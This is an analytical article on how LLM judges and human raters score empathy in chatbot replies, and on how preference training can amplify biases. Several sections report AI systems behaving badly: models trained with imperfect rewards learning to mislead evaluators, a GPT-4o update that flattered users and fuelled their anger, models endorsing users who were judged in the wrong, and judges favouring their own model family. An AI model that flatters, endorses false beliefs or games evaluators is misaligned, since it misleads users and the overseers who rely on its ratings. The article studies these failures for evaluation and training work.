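Trials take weeks and trained raters are expensive, while an LLM judge can score thousands of replies in an afternoon. Developers usually check how well a judge agrees with people before relying on it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), for example, tried five prompts for its empathy judge and chose between them by agreement with human ratings.

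This check makes sense if people read emotions at least as well as the judge does. Otherwise, it is unclear who is wrong when they disagree. Suppose an LLM judge gives the pointed reply to the exam message a 5 and the paid worker gives it a 2. The judge may have detected that the man lied about his results, or it may just favor replies that sound insightful. Its agreement score drops by the same amount either way. Choosing the prompt that best matches the raters can even make the judge worse, because a prompt that helped it detect hidden feelings could score lower than one that reproduced the raters' mistakes.

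*EmplifAI* (2026), a study of empathetic medical dialogue in Japanese, found that a Gemini judge largely agreed with people about smaller models' replies but was clearly limited in judging those of a stronger GPT model. The researchers advise choosing a judge that can outperform the models it evaluates. No model can meet that standard when the strongest model available is being evaluated, and a human panel may not meet it either.

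### How often models agree with people

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and researchers at three universities. It uses 300 unfinished dialogues between someone with a problem and a supporter. Most come from ESConv, a collection of conversations between online workers. The researchers rewrote 20 dialogues so that the person seeking support becomes hostile. Three people and at least 16 models each wrote the supporter's next message in one to three sentences.

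Raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. The researchers asked them to pick the reply that continued the conversation in the most natural and empathic way, and gave them no rubric. The LLM judges got a rubric with five qualities, including validating feelings, tracking specific details and moving the conversation forward. According to one figure caption, however, the raters used the rubric too, which would make their agreement with the models less impressive. No judge scored replies from its own model family.

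When people compared a model's reply with a human's, they chose the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's about 57% of the time. The LLM judges agreed with people on 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, while people agreed with one another on 79.5%.

The judges met the usual standard, but many of HEART's comparisons are easy because the systems differ widely in quality, with overall win rates from 11% to 86%. A developer choosing between two versions of one model mostly has to compare replies of similar quality. In HEART's ambiguous cases, the judges agreed with people only 61.3% of the time.

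That figure is lower partly because the researchers defined ambiguous cases as those where the five raters had no clear consensus. If the raters split three to two between two replies, a sixth person would side with the majority only about 60% of the time, so the model judges may have done no worse than another person would have.

When the language models disagreed with people, they tended to choose warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." If they had disagreed because they detected more than people did, they should have leaned towards the more specific replies, so people seem to have been the better judges in these cases.

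Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second on the leaderboard, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the ranking. It matters less for the agreement figures.

### Which qualities a model can score

An overall preference doesn't show which qualities of a reply a judge handles well. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven qualities separately using the MentalAlign-70k dataset, which has 1,000 mental health messages, each with one human reply and nine from AI models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the replies from 1 to 5 on each quality, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

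The researchers averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations, left out the scores judges gave their own replies, and compared each judge with the experts. They used the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores constant differences in strictness. The ranges below run from the lowest of the four judges to the highest.

| Quality | Consistency with the experts (ICC) | Judge's average minus the experts' |
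|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

On guidance and informativeness, the judges ranked the models much as the experts did. Their empathy rankings were nearly as close to the experts', but they gave much higher scores. Badawi and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can correct a constant bias by subtracting it. For empathy this will only partly work, because the average score GPT-4o gave was 4.78 out of 5. If it gives a 5 both to replies the experts consider good and to replies they consider excellent, subtracting the bias won't distinguish between them.

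The empathy figures are also uncertain because they come from ranking only nine models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 0.91 runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

A judge can rank nine averages much more easily than it can score one reply. The paper's mean squared errors imply that, even after subtracting the bias, a judge's empathy score for a single reply typically differed from the experts' score by almost 0.9 points. Some of that error must come from the experts, given how much psychiatrists can differ. Still, a judge that is good at comparing models across 1,000 conversations may be poor at picking out the ten replies that a clinician ought to read.

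Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges can't yet automate safety ratings reliably, and that affective qualities such as empathy also need human oversight. A narrow range of scores explains some of the trouble with safety and relevance. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little variation to agree about. But the judges must also have had some real difficulty with relevance, because the experts' averages for understanding covered almost exactly the same range, and three of the four judges still reached 0.79 or more on understanding.

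People would need to judge safety even if the ICC were high, because a model can rank averages well and still miss a rare dangerous reply. People should also judge dismissiveness for now, since it was the exception when Kumar and colleagues found good agreement between model and experts (kappa was only 0.17). Endorsement looks more promising for model judges, since those in Chi and colleagues' study agreed moderately well with trained annotators on it.

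### When models confirm other models

HEART's judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. Each judge disagreed with the human choice on about 21.3% of comparisons. If those disagreements had been independent, two judges would have agreed with each other on only about 66% of comparisons (0.787² + 0.213²). To agree on 85.9%, both must have disagreed with the human choice on about 14% of comparisons, which is half of those where at least one did. Ties make this calculation rough, but the gap is too large for ties to explain.

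So the judges had something in common that the people lacked. It could have been better perception, but shared preferences are at least as plausible, because developers train models on overlapping text and then reward them for replies that similar groups of raters like. A judge trained this way may give high scores to the familiar formula of apology and validation wherever it appears. HEART's finding about generic warmth also suggests this.

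In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied more deliberately on agreement among models. They argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Their rubric began with nine parts, such as holding back advice and accurately naming feelings. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 74 conversations between people, and its scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three models from other families.

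The judges' correlation with the participants' own ratings was only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied scores better. Huang and colleagues reasonably attribute part of this to participants giving mostly high marks, so the low correlation doesn't refute the rubric. The high correlation among the four models is only weak support for it, because models can agree by sharing the same errors. They also all scored with the same written definitions, so their agreement partly reflects how clear those definitions are.

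Adding more LLM judges wouldn't solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of models' behaviour with the models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves. LLM judges' ratings of the behaviour tended to match those answers, but people's ratings did not. A developer who used only LLM judges, however many, could conclude that the questionnaire was valid.

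Huang and colleagues have better evidence from a test in which they knew which way the scores should move. They told GPT-5 to listen and reflect unless the user asked for advice, and the main judge's score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points on a ten-point scale. Scores from judges in two other model families rose by 1.67 and 1.50 points. All three scores moved in the right direction, which agreement between the judges couldn't have shown by itself, but the main judge's increase was more than twice as large as either of the others.

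### Whether judges favour their own family

An LLM judge may also prefer replies from its own developer's models. A Claude judge ranking Claude first doesn't establish this, because Claude's replies may be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each model family's answers. The paper recommends giving the same replies to different judges and checking whether a family's replies do better with their own judge than with the others. By that measure, all four families tested favoured their own replies, by 3 to 8 percentage points. However, the study used general prompts and fairly old models.

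*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) includes scores that allow a similar check on emotional support. Five models each held simulated ten-turn mental health sessions, and the same five scored all the sessions from 1 to 5 for empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness combined. Four of the five judges put Claude first and GPT second, but the margins varied widely between judges.

| Judge | Claude's score | GPT's score | Claude's lead |
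|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.84 | 3.39 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | 3.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.05 | 3.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.67 | 4.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.86 | 4.04 | −0.18 |

Claude gave itself almost twice the lead that any other judge gave it. Wider use of the scale doesn't fully explain this, because Claude put GPT 1.65 points above Qwen, the weakest model, while Gemini put them 2.26 points apart. Claude's lead looks like favouritism, although Claude could also be right about something the other judges undervalue. GPT and Gemini showed little sign of favouritism, since both ranked Claude above themselves.

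*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports the most direct test with recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 400 replies from AI companions on a five-point scale, without being told which model had written each one. GPT-6 Pro's score minus Fable's was 0.27 points higher for GPT replies than for the rest, and 0.18 points lower for Claude replies, so each judge scored its own developer's models relatively higher. With only two judges, the results can't show which of them was biased. The judges may also have different standards that happen to suit their own developers' models.

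Two other studies of emotional conversations found no sign that judges favor models from their own family. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a GPT-4o judge was no more generous, relative to human ratings, to GPT-4o than to other models. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) lists GPT-5's and Claude's scores for six AI companions. On average, GPT-5 scored the two GPT companions 0.40 points higher than Claude did, and the other four about 0.43 points higher.

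Research on other kinds of text is just as mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that favouritism could shift a model's score on a medical chat benchmark by up to 10 points out of 100, and that questions about communication were particularly prone to it. But several judges in that study judged their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference under blind judging after controlling for quality and strictness, but the judgments shifted when the outputs were labelled. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

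Hiding names may not be enough to stop judge models from favouring text from their own family, and one likely reason is that they favour text they can easily predict. In Awuni and colleagues' study, text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the favouritism by 61%.

An evaluator can therefore expect favouritism of a few tenths of a point from some judges and none from others. That can decide a close comparison, and it is easy to exclude judges from the model families under test, as HEART did. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, likewise uses models from different providers to play the user and to judge. But excluding a judge's own family doesn't remove preferences that judges from different families share. HEART's judges preferred generic warmth even in replies from other families.

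### Testing a judge with known answers

To test whether a judge can recognize feelings, an evaluator needs items whose correct answers come from neither the judge nor a panel of raters.

One way to get them is to write pairs of replies that differ only in whether they read the message correctly. For the exam message, the accurate reply could be: "I'm so sorry. Keeping the results from your family sounds lonely, as though you'd be ashamed for them to know." The other could be: "I'm so sorry. Waiting for the results with your family sounds stressful, as though you're afraid of what's to come." Both have 20 words and the same apology. The man has said that he failed, but the second reply takes his lie at face value, so a judge that prefers it has made a plain mistake. In other pairs, the weaker reply can leave out the cue.

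The evaluator can also change the message and keep the reply. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges for document-based question answering, uses a similar method, in which a model changes a fact in the source and a check confirms that the right answer has changed. Here, the evaluator would delete the sentence about the late results. Someone should then check that nothing left in the message implies shame, since the restaurant booking may hint at it. If nothing does, the pointed reply has much less reason to suggest shame, and its score should fall. A judge that gives it a 5 both times is rewarding it for sounding insightful.

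Judges can fail badly on tests like these. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote pairs of replies, one to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave both replies the correct verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave them the same verdict in 39.6%, and got the rest backwards. Stronger judges will probably do better, but the test is cheap enough to run on any of them.

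The evaluator should also test the judge on real messages whose writers privately reported their feelings before seeing a reply. Invented items have clearer answers but may be artificial, while real people sometimes conceal what they feel. A judge is more convincing if it does well on both kinds.

The evaluator should control length and warmth separately, making the accurate reply the longer or warmer one in some pairs and the inaccurate reply in others. LLM judges are very sensitive to length. In the study of models' self-reports, their ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for people. The evaluator should also show every pair in both orders. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time.

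Human raters should take the same test as the LLM judges, and the judges should come from several model families. Suppose an evaluator has 200 messages, each with the writer's private report of what they felt, and writes two replies to each message. The replies are equally long and warm, but one misreads the writer. A panel of lay raters and one LLM judge each choose the better reply.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
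|---|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Panel wrong | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge was right on 82% of the pairs and the panel on 70%. They disagreed on 64 pairs, and the judge was right about 44 of those, a split that coin tosses would produce less than 1% of the time. They agreed on the other 136 pairs, or 68%. The judge looks mediocre by the usual check, which measures agreement with the panel, so a developer might discard it.

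Suppose the evaluator takes 100 more pairs and adds a sentence of generic sympathy to each inaccurate reply, and the judge's accuracy drops to 58%. The judge can tell which reply fits the writer's feelings, but it often prefers the warmer reply even when it is less accurate. Real replies differ in warmth, so the earlier 82% would greatly overstate how well the judge scores them. The evaluator could ask the judge narrower questions, such as which feeling the reply attributes to the writer and which words in the message support it, and then test it on both sets again.

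### Letting raters read the judge's reasons

Raters who overlooked something might change their minds after reading the judge's explanation. Once the paid worker has scored the pointed reply, an evaluator could show her the judge's explanation that the man already knew he had failed when he told his family the results were late. She can check this against the message in a few seconds. If she then raises her score, she has learned something about the message and hasn't just deferred to the judge.

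But a fluent explanation can make a feeling seem obvious when it isn't there. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community discussions by theme, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People tended to adopt the suggested labels, which significantly changed the overall results. The models' measured performance also rose significantly when the assisted labels were used as the answer key.

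Those suggestions came without reasons. Reasons would give raters something to check, but they might also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

The 200 pairs can show which effect is stronger. Suppose the panel reads the judge's reasons for the 64 pairs on which the panel and the judge disagreed. The panel switches to the judge's answer on 30 of the 44 pairs where the judge was right, and on 12 of the 20 where the judge was wrong. The panel is now right on 158 pairs instead of 140, so the reasons seem to have helped.

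However, the panel accepted 68% of the good reasons and 60% of the bad ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. It improved mainly because it deferred to a judge that was right more often than not. On messages where the judge was usually wrong, the same deference would make the panel worse. Deference also raised the agreement between judge and panel from 68% to 89%, although the judge hadn't changed. If a developer reported only the 89%, the judge would look excellent.

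Raters should record their first score before they see any explanation, and the evaluator should keep both scores. Each explanation should quote the words in the message that it relies on. Some explanations should argue for the wrong reply, so that the evaluator can measure how often raters accept a bad argument.

Most everyday messages come without a private report, and for those the first scores should remain official. The second scores can still help the evaluator decide whom to ask. If several raters change their minds because of the same sentence about late results, the evaluator has a good reason to contact the man who wrote it.

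## Training models on ratings of empathy

When a rater mistakenly gives the pointed reply a 2 in an evaluation, the worst result is a misleading report. But developers also train models on ratings like hers, and then her mistake changes how the model replies to other people.

### From a choice between replies to a reward

In preference-based training, a model writes two answers to the same message, such as the warm and pointed replies to the man who failed his exam, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices from paid raters, users or other models.

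They then fit a reward model, which takes in a message and a reply and produces a single number. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the chance that one reply beats another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reply whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability.

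Next, the original model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Unchecked, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

training goal = average reward − penalty weight × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If training reaches the best possible value of this goal, each reply's new probability is proportional to

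old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

Penalty weights are often well below 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies small differences in reward.

Companies combine this method with others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several factors the company considers when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says that developers now often also use synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

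### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of replies to the man who thinks his sister booked the restaurant to humiliate him. The replies in each pair are equally warm, but only one agrees with him about her motives. In 55% of pairs, raters prefer the reply that agrees with him, so the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsing by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that endorsed half the time before training (odds of 1 to 1) endorses 88% of the time afterward (odds of 7.4 to 1).

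| Endorsed before training | Penalty weight | Endorses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 45% |

These figures assume that the replies differ only in endorsement, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches its optimum, and that no other reward counteracts the bias. Developers often stop training before that point, and a reward model may miss or overestimate such a small gap. The 88% therefore illustrates how strongly training can magnify a bias, but doesn't predict the result for any real model.

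Such a bias is also easy to miss. An evaluator needs about 780 pairs that differ only in endorsement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split. With 100 pairs, the evaluator would usually fail to detect the preference.

### What can go wrong

Ratings of empathy can mislead training in several ways, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Failure | What happens | State of the evidence |
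|---|---|---|
| Missed perceptiveness | Raters overlook what a reply noticed, so noticing earns no reward | Inferred |
| Rewarded warmth | Visible warmth earns the reward instead | Researchers have shown that warmth raises scores, but not that it replaces perceptiveness |
| Unnoticed agreement | People approve of replies that endorse a mistaken or harmful account | Researchers have shown the approval, and OpenAI has described its likely effect on one released model |

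### When the perceptive reply loses

Suppose one rater in five notices that the man lied about his results and always picks the pointed reply, while the others pick it 30% of the time. The pointed reply then wins 44% of comparisons (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3), so its reward is 0.24 lower than the other reply's. Under the earlier assumptions, a model that initially wrote pointed replies half the time would end up writing them 8% of the time. It might still detect the man's shame but would seldom mention it.

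That result comes only from arithmetic. None of the studies in this section measured whether preference-based training makes a model's replies less perceptive. A developer could test this by comparing one model's replies, before and after training, to messages whose writers had privately reported their feelings. If the model's empathy ratings rose while its replies named the right feeling less often, that would show that the failure happens in practice.

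The closest evidence comes from two kinds of tasks with right answers, question answering and programming. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.

The researchers then trained models by rewarding them only when an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

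Being right was therefore not enough to win approval. Raters could just as easily disapprove of a correct reading of someone's feelings, which is harder to check than a program. But a perceptive reply can at least include the evidence for its reading. If the pointed reply had mentioned the restaurant booking, more raters might have seen why it suggested shame.

### When warmth earns the reward

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an October 2026 paper, includes a simple test showing that warmth raises empathy scores. The researchers gave models different standing instructions and had GPT-4o rate the empathy of their replies to counselling questions on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.67 when told to be concise and avoid emotional language, and 4.73 when told to be deeply compassionate. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 3.47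 to 4.69.

The instructions contained no information about what anyone felt. They may have led the models to attend more to feelings, but most of a gain that large probably came from the wording of the responses. A developer who used these scores as a reward would mainly reinforce compassionate language.

The same researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly on an empathy reward. Before each reply, the model wrote a short analysis of the person's situation. Another small model scored whether the analysis captured the person's point of view, whether the reply expressed empathy well, and whether it met an unspoken need. These three criteria resemble the phases of Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle.

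The reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which limits how far warmth can make up for misunderstanding. A reply that scored 1 for expression, 1 for meeting the need and 0.2 for understanding would have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43.

Training raised the model's score on the counselling questions from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 35% to 29% and its score on a test of honesty from 26% to 20%. The honesty test had only 125 items, so that drop could be chance. The researchers trained only one model, once, and didn't test whether it had become better at reading people. The small judge scored understanding without information about what the person really felt, so it may have rewarded analyses that merely sounded insightful.

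### When people reward agreement

The 2024 experiments were about answers that someone could check. Over the next two years, OpenAI and outside researchers found a similar problem in personal conversations, where users often can't tell that anything is wrong.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

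Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It gave no figures for the size of the effect and had changed several things at once. The episode shows that a sycophantic model can get good user ratings, but we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

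Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models endorse people's actions and how this affects people. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

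The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its replies more highly.

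Judging from the confidence interval, those quality ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation, so a random rating of the endorsing model would be higher than a random rating of the other about 59% of the time. If raters preferred endorsing replies at that rate, then by the formula, training would turn a model that endorsed half the time into one that endorsed about 97% of the time. This estimate is rough because each person talked to only one model and rated a whole conversation.

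In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from endorsement. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. Making a sycophantic model sound colder is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and a model can disagree while staying warm.

One limit of the experiments is that they compared endorsement only with disapproval, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to make amends. The made-up scenarios are stronger on this point because the Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and willingness to make amends still fell.

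Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar effects in real use. They used a privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they might lead someone to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to Claude, or act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort a person's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

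In these cases, the model usually validated what users already believed, including their theories about what someone else was thinking, and rarely invented facts. For example, it labelled partners "narcissistic" or confirmed users' beliefs that relatives were conspiring against them.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The set includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and potential for harm doesn't mean that harm occurred. Someone might also reasonably want a model to decide something for them. Still, a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would reward these conversations more often than ordinary ones.

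Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. Adding honesty to the instructions for a reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will penalise endorsement.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Rewarding a model for empathy will probably make it warmer, and warmth may have drawbacks of its own. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o make the replies warmer without changing the content, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. No raters were involved, so the experiment tests the effects of warmth separately from those of training on ratings.

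The researchers then asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more errors than the originals, especially when the person asking sounded sad or had stated a false belief.

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
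| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but its average increases for the four tasks are all lower, from 4.9 to 8.6 points. The larger gap for sadness matters most for emotional support, because support chatbots are meant for people who are sad.

The losses could have come from retraining itself rather than from warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. These models did about as well as the originals or better.

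*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes the conclusion. The study rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that Ibrahim's team didn't have, in which some models were trained on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone. If warmth causes the damage, these models should do better than the warm ones.

They didn't. The table averages the changes on the four tests that both teams used.

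| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.3 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.8 points | +3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −13.3 points | −6.8 points |

The researchers blame a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, most of which need one short, factual answer. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Models trained on it lost much less, even when every reply was warm.

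This is good evidence that retraining can damage a small model without any change in warmth, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim's cold models stayed accurate. Size may be one reason, since the new experiments used only models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold models were all much larger. Another possible reason is that cold replies are direct and concise, which may help on factual questions. Running both controls on small and large models would help test these explanations.

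The new results also don't rule out that warmth itself does some harm. The researchers compared two versions of the smaller training set, one with warm replies throughout and one with replies whose tone suited the task, such as a firm tone for correcting mistakes. Training on the uniformly warm replies lowered scores on the honesty test by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Training on the replies with a suitable tone lowered scores by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised them by 20 in the third.

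The paper provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. On its main test of sycophancy, the three models resisted agreeing with the user only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so their scores could hardly fall. Ibrahim's finding about false beliefs is therefore still the better evidence.

### Checking the empathy scorers

The October paper also tests automatic empathy scorers, which a developer might want to use as rewards. The researchers trained several on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings and compared them with GPT-4o, Gemini and an older warmth score.

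Researchers had GPT-4o write an empathetic and a detached reply, similar in length and content, to each of roughly 1,000 everyday or factual questions. A smaller model wrote a short, neutral reply to each. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether each scorer ranked the replies in the same order as the people's median ratings.

| Scorer | Overall agreement | Empathetic or detached, similar length | Empathetic or short and neutral |
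|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 60% | almost 100% |
| Best trained scorer on similar-length pairs | 76% | 61% | 91% |
| Older warmth score | 31% | 51% | 12% |

The overall figures combine a very easy comparison with a hard one. Almost any reader can tell a sympathetic paragraph from a terse sentence, but when replies were similar in length and content, the scorers did little better than chance. The researchers counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers these figures somewhat. Training requires telling similar replies apart, because a model's two attempts at a reply are usually alike.

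A model trained to maximise the older score might learn to be curt, because "Just OK." scored 0.187 and "That sounds really tough, I am so sorry you are going through this." scored only 0.122. Ibrahim's team used this score to track warmth, but the experiment doesn't depend on it because people also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer.

### Separating comfort from endorsement

The most direct remedy is to reward comfort and penalise endorsement separately. Chi and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible. In 8,930 replies from GPT-5.6, soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reply could be very comforting whether or not it took the user's side. However, training could raise this correlation if endorsing people turns out to be an easy way to comfort them.

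In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.40 for endorsement would change the reward gap from +0.20 to −0.20, and the model would endorse 12% of the time instead of 88%. But this requires a detector that catches every endorsement. If it catches 60%, as the lay majority did in Chi's study, and misses the rest at random, the model would endorse 40% of the time.

If the detector always misses the same kind of endorsement, the result is much worse. It might catch "She meant to humiliate you" but miss "It must be so painful to have a sister who would do that." The second sentence also treats his guess as a fact, but it sounds like sympathy. Suppose 40% of the model's endorsements take this form before training. After training, the model still endorses 75% of the time, nearly always in this form. A larger penalty hardly helps, because it applies only to endorsements the detector catches. Developers would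 do better to look for missed endorsements after each round of training and improve the detector.

A flat penalty would also teach the model to doubt people who are right, so the penalty should apply only when the message doesn't support the claim. Whether it does is harder to judge.

A second reward helps only if it measures something the first one misses. The evidence from real training is mixed. OpenAI's main reward apparently restrained sycophancy until the other changes weakened that reward's influence. In the empathy training of Qwen2.5-7B, the reward included a smaller term for accuracy and objectivity, but factual recall still fell. The judge had no reference answers, so it could reward replies that only seemed accurate.

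### Experts and their disagreements

Experts can catch endorsements that lay raters overlook, and developers may not need many expert labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. But a few experts' habits can then affect everyone who uses the model.

Asking experts to choose between two replies keeps differences in their strictness from affecting the result, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their preference. In tests of the empathy scorers, ordinary users' scores varied widely, but they tended to agree on which reply was more empathetic.

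Having experts compare replies doesn't resolve their differences of principle, such as those among the three psychiatrists. A model can also learn the visible habits that experts reward, such as paraphrasing. Expert choices are most useful on pairs where the more polished reply is wrong, because a model can't do well on those through style.

OpenAI's experience suggests that experts could also be allowed to block a release. Its testers, who were model designers rather than clinicians, sensed a problem that had not shown up in the user ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

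Averaging can also hide what raters want. A 55% preference for endorsement could mean that everyone slightly favours it, or that 10% of raters always choose it while the rest are indifferent. Both cases produce the same reward gap, so the model endorses 88% of the time for everyone, even if only a tenth of raters prefer endorsement.

A developer could instead fit a separate reward model for each group of raters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But if the model can guess which group a user belongs to, it can satisfy each group's reward model by endorsing the people who like endorsement and disagreeing with those who don't, which would still be sycophancy.

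A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score any group gives. This protects people whose low scores would be lost in an average, but it favours dull replies. If three psychiatrists score the pointed reply 4, 2 and 3 and all give the bland one 3, the bland reply ranks higher because its lowest score is 3 rather than 2. Jafari and colleagues make a good case for preserving disagreement, but they didn't train a model this way, so the effects are unknown.

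### Waiting for later feedback

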